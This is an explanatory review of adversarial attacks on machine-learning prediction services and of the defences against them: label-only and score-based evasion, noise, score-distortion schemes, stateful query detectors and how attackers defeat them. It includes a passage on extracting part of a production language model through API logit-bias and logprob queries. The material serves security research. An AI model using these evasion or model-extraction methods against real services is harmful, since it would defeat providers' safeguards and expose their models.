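| A plausible appearance | A banned visitor who has to get past face-recognition cameras and human guards |
| A message or function | A spammer's advertisement, or malware that has to run |
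| Nothing | A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition |

Someone pirating a boxing match has to evade an automatic copyright check, but the viewers are on the pirate's side. They will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such methods, including filming a television screen. These changes are enormous by the norms that researchers use to measure changes to an image. Even shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel, which few people would notice, usually counts as a large change.

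Obvious changes can also be very effective. Goodman's team applied ordinary image processing to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring reduced a standard network's accuracy from 77% to 20%, and rotation reduced it to 30%, although people could still recognise the contents. An attacker can make these changes without querying the service, using a substitute model or knowing anything about machine learning.

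Sometimes the easiest attack doesn't involve the model. Many papers justify their work with the example of an attacker who puts subtle marks on a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer's team point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes less skill and works in any light.

The standard rules also give the attacker a fixed starting picture, but many real attackers can choose their own. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each violent photograph, someone who submits 20 different unaltered ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. This attacker benefits from the filter's error rate on unaltered pictures, which adversarial training often increases.

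Gilmer's objection weakens claims about defences more than claims about attacks. An attacker who can evade a filter with changes of at most 13 brightness steps can still do so when also allowed to crop and blur the picture, so a successful attack under the standard rules reveals a real weakness. But a model that withstands every change of up to 13 steps may still fail on a cropped picture, so a successful defence may protect only against attackers who follow those rules. Gilmer's team do not dispute that attackers benefit from subtlety. A less visible attack may work for longer before anyone notices, and is easier to deny.

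### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from plausible scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do and concluded that attackers use simple tactics. The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, and found no real incident that was caused by adversarial examples.

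Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. The researchers examined the phishing pages among them and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that security experts had known for decades.

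This is direct evidence about criminals, which is rare in the field, but the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. It would not include a phishing page that the detector had confidently declared safe. Successful adversarial examples are also hard to recognise afterwards, since they may look like any other wrong answer to the service. Apruzzese's team are more careful than their title. In their presentation of the paper, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

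Their explanation is that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, and skilled labour is part of the cost. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the lower query count may have taken more working time. Apruzzese's team reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

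The target is also usually a larger system that contains the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer who tests a message learns little about which layer caught it.

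*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. One reason it gives is that outsiders cannot query such a system freely. That reason does not apply to a prediction API, which is more exposed because the company selling the predictions invites outsiders to query its model.

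*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might use fuzzing, which means trying many random variations of a file and keeping the best. Like the random search in Square Attack, fuzzing needs no gradient, so evidence that criminals don't compute gradients doesn't show that they never search by querying the service.

### The reply that attackers will compute gradients after all

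Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that attackers can use gradients even when they see only labels and the service actively defends itself. Fabio Pierazzi co-wrote both this paper and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The two positions are compatible because *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* concerns what attackers have done, not what they are able to do.

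The argument does not require the gradient of the target model. A label-only attack such as HopSkipJump has settings, including the size of its steps, and an attacker can add evasive moves such as rotating each query slightly. Tsingenopoulos's team treat the choice of settings and moves as a policy π, a rule that gives each option a probability and has adjustable parameters θ. A complete attack earns a reward R of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient theorem, then gives the slope of the success rate. In its simplest form, where the attacker makes one choice a per attack,

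slope of the average reward = E[ R × ∇ log π(a) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Everything on the right-hand side is available to the attacker, who knows the policy and observes whether each attack succeeds.

For example, suppose an attacker uses large steps with probability p and small steps otherwise. Against a particular defence, large steps succeed 60% of the time and small steps 20%. The overall success rate is 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, which has a slope of 0.4, so the attacker should raise p. The attacker does not know the 60% and 20% beforehand but can estimate the slope by running attacks and recording the results. With many settings, the attacker can use the same calculation to adjust all of them together.

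The reasoning establishes that neither hidden weights nor a hidden defence prevents gradient-based learning, but it shows much less about how difficult that learning is. Each observation of R takes a complete attack, which may use hundreds of queries, and the attacker needs many observations to estimate the slope well. The attacker also has to learn faster than the service changes its defence, but the paper's argument assumes that a deployed defence stays fixed while the attacker learns. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues support their claims with theory and did not test them on a live service.

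The economic argument may also weaken with time, because attackers can use attacks that others have invented. Liu's team published the code for DPAttack and acknowledged that criminals could use it to evade content filters. By 2026, using a method that required a specialist in 2022 may take little more than a download. Still, someone whose picture already gets through after cropping doesn't need the code.

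### Documented evasions of deployed classifiers

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains several cases of someone evading a commercial product. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, an unofficial copy of one ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise, meaning researchers carried out the attack to demonstrate a weakness.

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber reported that Cylance's antivirus model was strongly biased in favour of one video game. According to Skylight's account in the AI Incident Database, adding a list of text strings to a malicious file was enough to change its score and avoid detection. The malicious code stayed the same, so it still ran. The method worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. Skylight found the bias by studying the product's engine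 and model, which gave the firm far more information than an API customer would have.

The AI Incident Database lists this case, but Apruzzese's team searched the same database and found no real incident based on adversarial examples. Both can be true if a demonstration does not count as a real incident, which is why the distinction between demonstrations and crimes matters.

Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, objected that Skylight had published its report without first informing Cylance. Skylight did withhold the name of the game, to give Cylance time to act before criminals could copy the method. Cylance then added checks against tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software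 flaws, expected the patch to stop the particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution to the underlying weakness, which it considered common to machine-learning models.

PromptRiskDB describes two other ATLAS cases in which researchers evaded a security model. In 2020, a team at Palo Alto Networks used a general rule for altering domain names to evade a neural network that recognises the ones botnets generate. In the other case, researchers used the gradients of a substitute model to alter malware, and most of the altered files evaded the antimalware model they targeted. Gradient-based evasion has therefore worked on a security model, outside purely academic image tests, but the attackers were again researchers.

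Likewise, the results from 2025 and 2026 described here, including the tests on commercial image services, multimodal models and a production malware detector, show that current systems remain vulnerable, not that criminals are exploiting the weakness. The clearest examples of actual misuse are older and simpler: the phishing pages of 2022, the pirates' cropped broadcasts and decades of disguised spam.

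The closest documented case to a query attack on a prediction service involves Proofpoint, a company that filters email. Its system wrote each message's scores into the headers, where recipients could read them. Researchers collected these scores and trained a substitute model on them. According to PromptRiskDB, they learned from the substitute that words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" improved a message's score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" made it worse. They used these words to write malicious emails that received better scores from the real system, and presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019.

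In March 2020, NIST published the flaw in its national list of vulnerabilities. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) pointed out that the affected engine detects spam and that customers commonly use it with another scoring service. A better score from that one engine may therefore not have been enough to deliver a malicious message. Still, the researchers got the training data for their substitute from the scores in the headers, so they didn't need the model's weights or a way to break into Proofpoint's systems.

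## What does a service gain by revealing less or answering inexactly?

A service such as Proofpoint's can stop showing its scores. This is one of the easiest defences to adopt, since the provider changes only the answer, not the model. A provider can also round the scores, add noise, alter them on purpose or refuse to answer.

| What the service returns | Attacks this hinders | What honest customers lose |
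|---|---|---|
| Full scores | None | Nothing |
| Rounded scores | Score-based attacks that rely on small changes in the score | Fine differences between labels |
| The top label only | Score-based attacks | Any measure of confidence |
| Scores with random noise | Score-based attacks | Exact scores, and some accuracy if the noise can change the label |
| Altered scores with the right label | Score-based attacks that keep whatever seems to help | Reliable confidence on individual pictures |
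| A refusal when the model is unsure | Attacks whose results lie close to the decision boundary | Answers on difficult pictures |

### Less detail from the same model

Hiding the scores makes adversarial examples harder to find, though not for a transfer attacker. It does not make the model more robust. The change that turns the toy dog picture into a "cat" works whether or not the API reports the score.

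How much harder the search becomes depends on the best label-only attack available, and in 2022 the difference looked large. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared the score-based Square Attack with RamBoAttack, a label-only attack, on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy. With 2,500 queries per picture and an L2 budget of 0.5, Square Attack reduced the accuracy to 18.75%, while RamBoAttack did not reduce it. RamBoAttack became effective only with much larger changes, reducing the accuracy to 10.38% at an L2 budget of 2.5.

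On these figures, returning only labels would have stopped most attackers who wanted small changes. But DPAttack, which also needs only labels, fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of ImageNet pictures within 1,000 queries. The two tests used different pictures and norms, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but they show that a provider can't count on label-only attacks staying slow.

When a service hides its confidence scores, honest customers lose them permanently. A website that accepts labels with at least 95% confidence and sends the rest to a moderator could no longer tell which labels to send. Chen and colleagues think that real services have to tell customers when a model is likely to be wrong, so they look for defences that keep the scores.

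Rounding scores only partly hinders an attacker. Suppose a service rounds its scores to two decimal places, and the attacker tests a change that raises the true score by 0.001. The rounded score will rise by 0.01 about one time in ten and otherwise stay the same. If the attacker tests the change on ten slightly different versions of the picture, about one of them will show a rise, so the test takes roughly ten times as many queries. An attacker who makes larger changes, which move the score by several hundredths, needs almost no extra queries.

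Refusal can force the attacker to make a larger change. Suppose the toy service refuses to answer whenever the score is between −3 and +3. To turn the dog picture into a "cat", the attacker now needs an ε above 3.25 instead of 2.5. But the service also refuses every unaltered picture with a score in that range. Refusal also fails if the attacker is content with no answer, for instance because a website publishes any picture that its filter refuses to classify.

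### Noise and averaging

Suppose one query changes the score by 0.001, and the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. The noise hides the change, but the attacker can send the same picture n times and average the answers. If the noise is independent each time, the standard deviation of the average is

0.01 ÷ √n,

which falls to 0.001 when n = 100. An attack that took 1,000 queries therefore takes about 100,000. At the Product Search price, an attack that fitted within the free monthly allowance would now cost about $445.

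The factor of 100 is the square of the ratio between the noise and the change. An attacker whose changes move the score by 0.01 would need only about one query for each change. Averaging a hundred answers still leaves a typical error as large as the change, so even if the attacker knows the original picture's exact score, the average will give the wrong direction for the change about 16% of the time.

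If the service always adds the same noise to the same input, for example by calculating the noise from the pixel values, an attacker can't average it out by repeating a query. The attacker can instead send near-copies, each with a different pixel changed by one brightness step. If each near-copy gets different noise, averaging works again. If they all get the same noise, subtracting one score from another cancels it and reveals the slope directly.

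In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) instead add the noise to the picture before the model classifies it. The effect depends on how large this noise, ν, is compared with the attacker's test changes, μ. If ν is much larger than μ, the difference between the model's answers to two queries mostly reflects the noise.

For attacks that estimate gradients, they derive an upper limit on the expected number of queries, which grows in proportion to (ν/μ + 0.71)². When ν/μ is 10, the limit is about 230 times as high as without noise. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower limit. An attacker might need far fewer queries than the upper limit.

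Attackers can respond by making larger test changes. When ν and μ were both 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, Ilyas's random-direction attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin's team say earlier work overlooked this response and overestimated small noise. One example they give is *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), which reported that small noise could neutralise most query attacks. But larger test changes also give a rougher gradient estimate. In an ImageNet test, increasing μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

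Averaging is less effective against noise in the picture than against noise in the score, because the average score of many noisy copies of a picture generally differs from the score of the picture without noise. With ν at 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the random-direction attack failed on 48.4% of pictures without repeats, 36.1% with five repeats and 34.2% with ten, even though the query limit rose from 10,000 to 100,000.

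Qin and colleagues also tuned each attack, including its number of repeats, to the defence. The table shows how Square Attack then performed on an ImageNet network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Attack failed | Mean queries when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.90% | 0.0% | 76.5 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.00% | 10.1% | 81.5 |
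| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy pictures | 71.15% | 14.6% | 1,009.9 |
| Adversarial training | 61.60% | 15.9% | 1,109.0 |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 58.15% | 38.6% | 1,306.3 |

The weaker noise lowered accuracy for honest customers by almost two percentage points and barely slowed the successful attacks. The stronger noise, together with fine-tuning, made successful attacks about 13 times as long. That helps a service that can limit an attacker to a few hundred queries, but it is little use against someone who can make thousands.

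### Altering the scores but keeping the label

Chen and colleagues proposed a defence called AAA that deliberately misleads the attacker. A score-based attacker usually watches the margin, which is the model's raw score for the original label minus its highest score for any other label. The attacker keeps changes that reduce the margin, and the label flips when the margin falls below zero.

AAA divides the possible margins into intervals, 6 units long by default, and within each one makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls. In the interval nearest the boundary, it aims to report a true margin of m as 6 − m. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards a useful change.

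In tests on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09% after 2,500 queries. AAA kept accuracy at 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training and 49.15% for adding noise to the picture.

AAA also adjusts the scores to improve their calibration, meaning that labels given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.52 to 2.46 percentage points, but confidence can still be far off on individual pictures. If AAA reported a margin of 0.1 when the true margin was 5.9, the confidence could fall from as high as 99.7% to at most 52.5%, and a customer would treat a clear picture as doubtful. AAA does not always change the margin this much, because it balances calibration against deception.

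An attacker who suspects the trick can search in the opposite direction. When Chen's team tried this with 100 queries, accuracy fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, which makes the reported margin rise and fall in a smooth wave. It kept accuracy above 76% against the same kinds of attacker.

Fu and colleagues defeated both versions with an attacker who changes direction whenever progress stops. The attacker tries to lower the reported margin until 23 attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it until that stops working too, and keeps alternating. This works because every smooth stretch of the wave either rises or falls, so one of the two directions is right. With 2,500 queries on an ImageNet network called RegNet-Y, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 41.5% under AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% under the first version, AAA-linear.

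Their own method, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches. On the upper branch, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls. On the lower branch, it rises. The formulas and settings in the paper give these values:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | Lower | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | Upper | 4.39 |
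| 3.6 | Lower | 0.72 |

Moving from 3.9 to 3.8 looks like a large improvement, so the attacker keeps the change. Any further improvement within the same interval looks like a setback, so the search stalls. An attacker who tries to raise the reported margin gets stuck on the upper branch in the same way. To escape, the attacker has to jump to another interval in one step or accept apparent setbacks.

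Fu's team analyse a version of DLD that chooses the branch at random, and prove a limit on the chance of success for an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements. If no single change moves the margin by as much as 0.5 and both branches are equally likely, that chance is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%, even with unlimited queries. If single changes can move the margin by almost 2, the limit rises to 25%.

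The random version is unsuitable for practical use because an attacker can repeat a query until both answers have appeared, and then follow the upper branch. Fu and colleagues calculate that this takes five queries on average, but the correct figure is three, the same as for tossing a coin until both sides have come up. Because of this weakness, they recommend a fixed pattern, which always gives the same picture the same answer.

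They tested each defence against four search tactics on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 2,500 queries and an L∞ budget of 0.05. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the tactic that lowered it most.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise of 0.02 in the picture | 53.1% | 53.8% | 73.0% |
| AAA-linear | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
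| AAA-sine | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| DLD, fixed pattern | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

Simulated annealing, which randomly accepts some steps that seem to make the attack worse, worked best against DLD. It is a weak attack, since it left even the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, close to the 60.9% with DLD. DLD therefore helps mainly by making the attacker switch to a less efficient search. A better adaptive search could remove much of this benefit.

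The formulas suggest an attack that Fu's team did not test. With the recommended settings, the average of the two branches falls as the true margin falls, so an attacker who averages over near-copies can recover the right direction. Halfway through an interval, lowering the true margin by 0.5 lowers the average by only 0.1, while individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.5. By the same arithmetic as for noise, one test would take about 225 near-copies, which also have to differ enough to fall on both branches. The attack would need many queries, but the proof does not rule it out.

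In Fu and colleagues' tests, DLD was the best defence for a service that commits first and expects the attacker to adapt. They also call the outcome under DLD a Nash equilibrium, but their measurements do not support this. AAA-linear did slightly better than fixed-pattern DLD against simulated annealing on all three networks (68.5% compared with 66.3% on RegNet-Y), so the defender would gain by switching. The differences are small, however, and the team ran each experiment only once.

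That claim covers only attackers who use the scores. AAA and DLD change few or no labels, so a label-only attack works as well as before. With the same L∞ budget, DPAttack succeeded 97.5% of the time against ResNet-50. DLD was not tested on ResNet-50, but the gap suggests that the 60.9% figure greatly overstates how well a service using DLD would withstand an attacker who can choose the method.

### A complete round with language models

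Researchers exploited the outputs of language-model APIs to copy part of a model, and the providers then restricted those outputs. Although the researchers weren't trying to create adversarial examples, the providers faced the same choice about how much to reveal as a service defending against them.

A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Before the restrictions, OpenAI's API could return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens. Customers could also add a bias of up to 100 to the scores of as many as 300 tokens, for example to make the model choose among a few permitted answers.

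Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, combined these two features. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, which brings them into the top five alongside a reference token, then subtracts the bias to get their scores relative to the reference. By repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, the attacker learns every token's score, using one query for every four tokens.

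The second step uses linear algebra. The model may produce 100,000 token scores for each prompt, but it calculates them from a much shorter list of h internal numbers using a fixed matrix of weights. The lists of scores for different prompts therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions. The attacker can find h by collecting more than h lists and counting how many are linearly independent. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the same lists, up to an unknown linear transformation.

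With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered this layer from two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the size h, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes. The attack recovers only one layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it.

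OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that from 3 March the bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to 2024. These are customers' observations, but *llm api probs*, a technical blog post, describes the same restriction.

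Honest customers lost a useful feature. The customer who noticed the change had used a large bias to make the API report the logprobs of particular tokens. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another customer who wanted to sort headlines asked for the logprobs of labels such as "Arts" and "Sports", even if they were not among the most likely tokens.

The attack still worked after the restriction, but it needed more queries. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise the bias on another token until the model chooses that one instead. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two scores. The attacker finds it by binary search, just as label-only attacks on pictures search for a boundary. By testing many tokens together, Carlini's team reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per token, about 15 times as many as in the original attack. For a vocabulary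 of 100,000 tokens, one full list of scores would take 370,000 queries instead of 25,000.

Removing the bias feature would stop all these attacks, but many customers use it to control what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues also considered adding noise to the scores, which would make the answers less useful, and misleading attackers about h, which would barely affect customers. To mislead attackers, they added meaningless dimensions to GPT-2 Small so that an attacker would measure an h of 1,024 instead of the true 768. The additions were too small to noticeably affect the model's predictions.

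*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same weakness, argues that the leak doesn't need fixing because its benefits outweigh the harm to providers. For example, customers can use the scores to detect when a provider has changed its model, which makes providers more accountable. The paper also found that the more effective protections interfered with permitted uses or were expensive to implement.

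Some later models still returned scores. Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed 20 logprobs from a single call to identify the number format in which a model calculates its scores (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*). They found a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a 32-bit format in Gemini 2.0. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest scores can also reveal information the user did not ask about, and that as few as 100 examples are enough to predict it better than chance.

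Access to scores can also depend on which interface a customer uses. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a customer reported that Google's OpenAI-compatible interface rejected a request for logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Together, these findings show that OpenAI's 2024 restriction stopped customers from choosing which scores to see but did not remove all scores from its later models. They do not establish what the newest APIs return, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 are no longer their providers' newest models.

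## Can a service recognise an attack from its record of past queries?

Hiding or distorting the scores does almost nothing against a label-only attack, which never uses them. But the attacker still has to send many slightly different versions of the same picture, which most honest customers have no reason to do. A service that records its queries can look for this pattern. Researchers call this kind of defence stateful because the service's response to a picture depends on earlier ones.

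### Looking for near-copies

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the service keep a record of each account's recent queries. When a new picture arrives, the service takes three steps:

1. It runs the picture through an encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. It measures the distance from this list to those of the account's earlier queries, and averages the 50 smallest distances.
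3. If the average is below a threshold, it treats the account as an attacker's, and can close it.

The service uses an encoder because an attacker can easily manipulate pixel distances between pictures. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces an L2 change of 2.77, although the picture looks much the same. The team therefore trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to give similar lists of numbers to a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, and very different lists to two unrelated pictures.

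Storing the lists also takes less space than storing the pictures and reveals less about customers. But a stateful defence still has to keep some trace of what each picture contained. This would be a change for a service such as Google's, since Google says it processes ordinary online images in memory without writing them to disk.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a label-only version of the random-direction attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed an average of 325,200 queries to make one targeted adversarial example, and set off 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries. Since the service needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next one, it caught these attacks about as early as it could. If each alarm had led to an account being banned, an attacker using the Boundary Attack would have lost 288 accounts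 to make one adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues then tried disguising the queries, for example by randomly changing the brightness of each picture. The best disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose. With it, the random-direction attack succeeded on 76% of pictures and set off 97 alarms per success, or about one for every 138 queries. A simpler detector that compared pixels would have raised only 12 alarms, so the detector's encoder was worth using.

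A transfer attack leaves no trace in the record until the attacker submits the finished picture. To address this gap, one defence combined the detector with a model trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. This reduced the success rate of one type of transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the model's error rate on unaltered pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also misses an attacker who submits different unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong.

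### One record for all accounts

A separate record for each account protects the service only if accounts are hard to get. If an attacker sends 50 queries from each of many accounts, no single record contains enough queries for this detector to recognise the attack. Blacklight, a defence from 2022, therefore compares each query with those from every account.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how the defence Blacklight works. Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the picture into fragments and computes a hash of each one, a short code that is the same for identical data and almost certainly changes if the data change at all. The service keeps 50 hashes per picture in a shared table, where it can look up a match equally quickly however many queries it has stored. If a new picture shares too many hashes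 with an earlier one, the service refuses to classify it. It doesn't ban anyone, because a banned attacker could open another account.

The toy picture of four grey pixels shows why the rounding matters. Its brightness values are 120 and 125 in the top row and 140 and 145 in the bottom row. Suppose each row is a fragment, and the service divides each value by 50 and drops the remainder. All four values become 2, and so do the adversarial version's values of 124, 121, 144 and 141. Both its hashes therefore match those of the original, and the service recognises the near-copy.

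If the service divides by 5 instead, the top row changes from 24 and 25 to 24 and 24, and the bottom row from 28 and 29 to 28 and 28. Neither hash matches, so the near-copy looks like a new picture. But dividing by 50 has a drawback too, because any picture whose four values all lie between 100 and 149 gets the same hashes, even if it comes from another customer and shows something else.

### A looser test catches more honest customers

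Every stateful defence has a setting that decides how different two pictures can be and still count as similar. Allowing larger differences catches more disguised attacks but also wrongly flags more honest customers. This problem is worst for customers whose pictures really are alike, such as a shop that sends frames from a fixed security camera.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* measured the effect on Blacklight. The team tested it on four kinds of query sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries in each sequence. The table shows how many ImageNet sequences Blacklight flagged, first with its recommended settings and then with settings the team tuned for overall accuracy.

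| Sequence | Recommended settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Query attack | 100 | 41 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added each time | 76 | 0 |
| Successive frames from a camera | 96 | 0 |

Blacklight missed no attacks with the recommended settings, but it flagged almost every camera. With the tuned settings, it flagged no honest customers but missed more than half of the attacks. The tuned version comes from a team promoting a rival defence, and tuning for accuracy when three in four sequences are harmless favours settings that flag fewer sequences. Still, the two sets of results differ so much that the choice of settings matters.

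Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would raise a false alarm if the service received them all in random order. If alarms came independently at this rate, an honest customer who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of raising at least one. The chance is probably lower for a customer with a short record, because there are fewer stored pictures for a new one to resemble. The team acknowledge that a service in practice might need a lower false-alarm rate.

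### Attackers who find out what the service flags

An attacker benefits from knowing how different queries must be to avoid detection, because queries just past that limit still give useful answers. The service's reactions can reveal the limit. Chen and colleagues anticipated this and proposed keeping the encoder secret. They calculated that even efficient probing would reveal only about 5.6 bits of information for each account the attacker lost. They also suggested waiting some time after an alarm before closing the account, so that the attacker could not tell which query had triggered the alarm.

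Blacklight is more exposed in this respect. It refuses suspicious queries immediately but leaves accounts open, so an attacker can learn which queries look suspicious without losing the account. Feng and colleagues designed an attack strategy called OARS to exploit this weakness. The attacker first uses the service's responses to learn roughly how it measures similarity, then adjusts an existing attack so that its queries do not appear too similar. They applied OARS to six attacks and tested them against four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the detector with the encoder. On several datasets, the success rate of the best attacks rose from almost 0% against the strongest defence to almost 100% against all four, and changing the defences in response did not help much.

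A newer attack evaded Blacklight without using its refusals. Liu and colleagues modified DPAttack so that its queries looked less alike, and Blacklight detected none of the attempts, compared with 95% to 100% of attempts with rival attacks. This result covers only untargeted attacks on one ImageNet model, with at most 100 queries per picture. The modified attack succeeded on only 41% to 43% of pictures within that limit.

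The results for the unmodified DPAttack may be more worrying for a service. Blacklight detected 76.5% to 78% of those attempts, and 22% to 24.5% succeeded. These shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that nearly every attempt either succeeded within a few queries or was detected. A detector needs some past queries before it can identify a pattern, and some attacks now finish before it has enough. On commercial services, DPAttack's successes took a median of 15 to 23 queries. A detector that has to store 50 queries before it can raise an alarm would have missed most of them, even if the attacker had used a single account and hadn't disguised the queries.

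### False answers instead of refusals

If refusals help the attacker, the service can answer suspicious queries with a wrong label instead. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, study this option with a model they call an Adversarial Markov Game. In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' current moves. In this one the players take turns, and the game has the following parts:

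- **Players.** The attacker and the service. Honest queries count as chance events.
- **State.** Everything that matters at a given moment, including how close the attacker is to success and what the service has recorded.
- **Observations.** The attacker sees labels but does not know whether there is a defence. The service sees pictures but not who sent them or why.
- **Actions.** The attacker chooses the settings of the attack and, if necessary, how to disguise its queries. The service chooses whether to answer truthfully.
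- **Rewards.** The attacker gains by bringing the altered picture closer to the original. The service gains by intercepting attack queries and loses by misleading honest customers.

Each player looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. The paper calls the game zero-sum, but the rewards in its experiments are not exact opposites, because nobody gains when the service misleads an honest customer.

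In one defence, an encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, which serves as a position in space. The service draws a sphere around the last query it judged hostile. If a new query falls inside, the service returns the model's second most likely label instead of the first and re-centres the sphere on the new query. The simple version uses a fixed radius, while the learned version chooses a radius for each query.

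HopSkipJump finds its direction by averaging random patterns, each weighted by the label the service returns for it, so it depends on accurate labels. If the service returns the unhelpful label every time, all the patterns get the same weight and their average points in a random direction, which is nearly useless in 3,072 dimensions. The attacker also can't be sure that anything is wrong, because unhelpful labels are a normal part of the search.

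Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that any successful defence against HopSkipJump must use the record of past queries and must sometimes refuse to answer or give a false answer. Their argument for using the record is persuasive. Without it, the service has to give the same answer whenever it receives the same picture, so it cannot mislead an attacker without also misleading an honest customer who sends that picture. The claim that the service must sometimes refuse or answer falsely is too strong. Its proof relies on a theorem that HopSkipJump converges to a point where it can make no further local improvement, and assumes that this point lies within the perturbation budget. That assumption fails if the model has no adversarial example within the budget, since truthful answers then cannot lead the attacker to one.

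### Can an attacker learn to beat a fixed defence?

Suppose a service flags every query within a distance of 1.0 of an earlier one. An attacker who tries several spacings will notice that the attack progresses only above 1.0, and will space later queries just beyond that. If the service raises the limit to 1.5, the attacker has to search for a workable spacing again.

A fixed defence is part of the attacker's environment, like the model itself, so the attacker faces a one-player problem that reinforcement learning can solve by trial and error. The same is true for a service that faces a fixed attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that both sides have to keep adapting.

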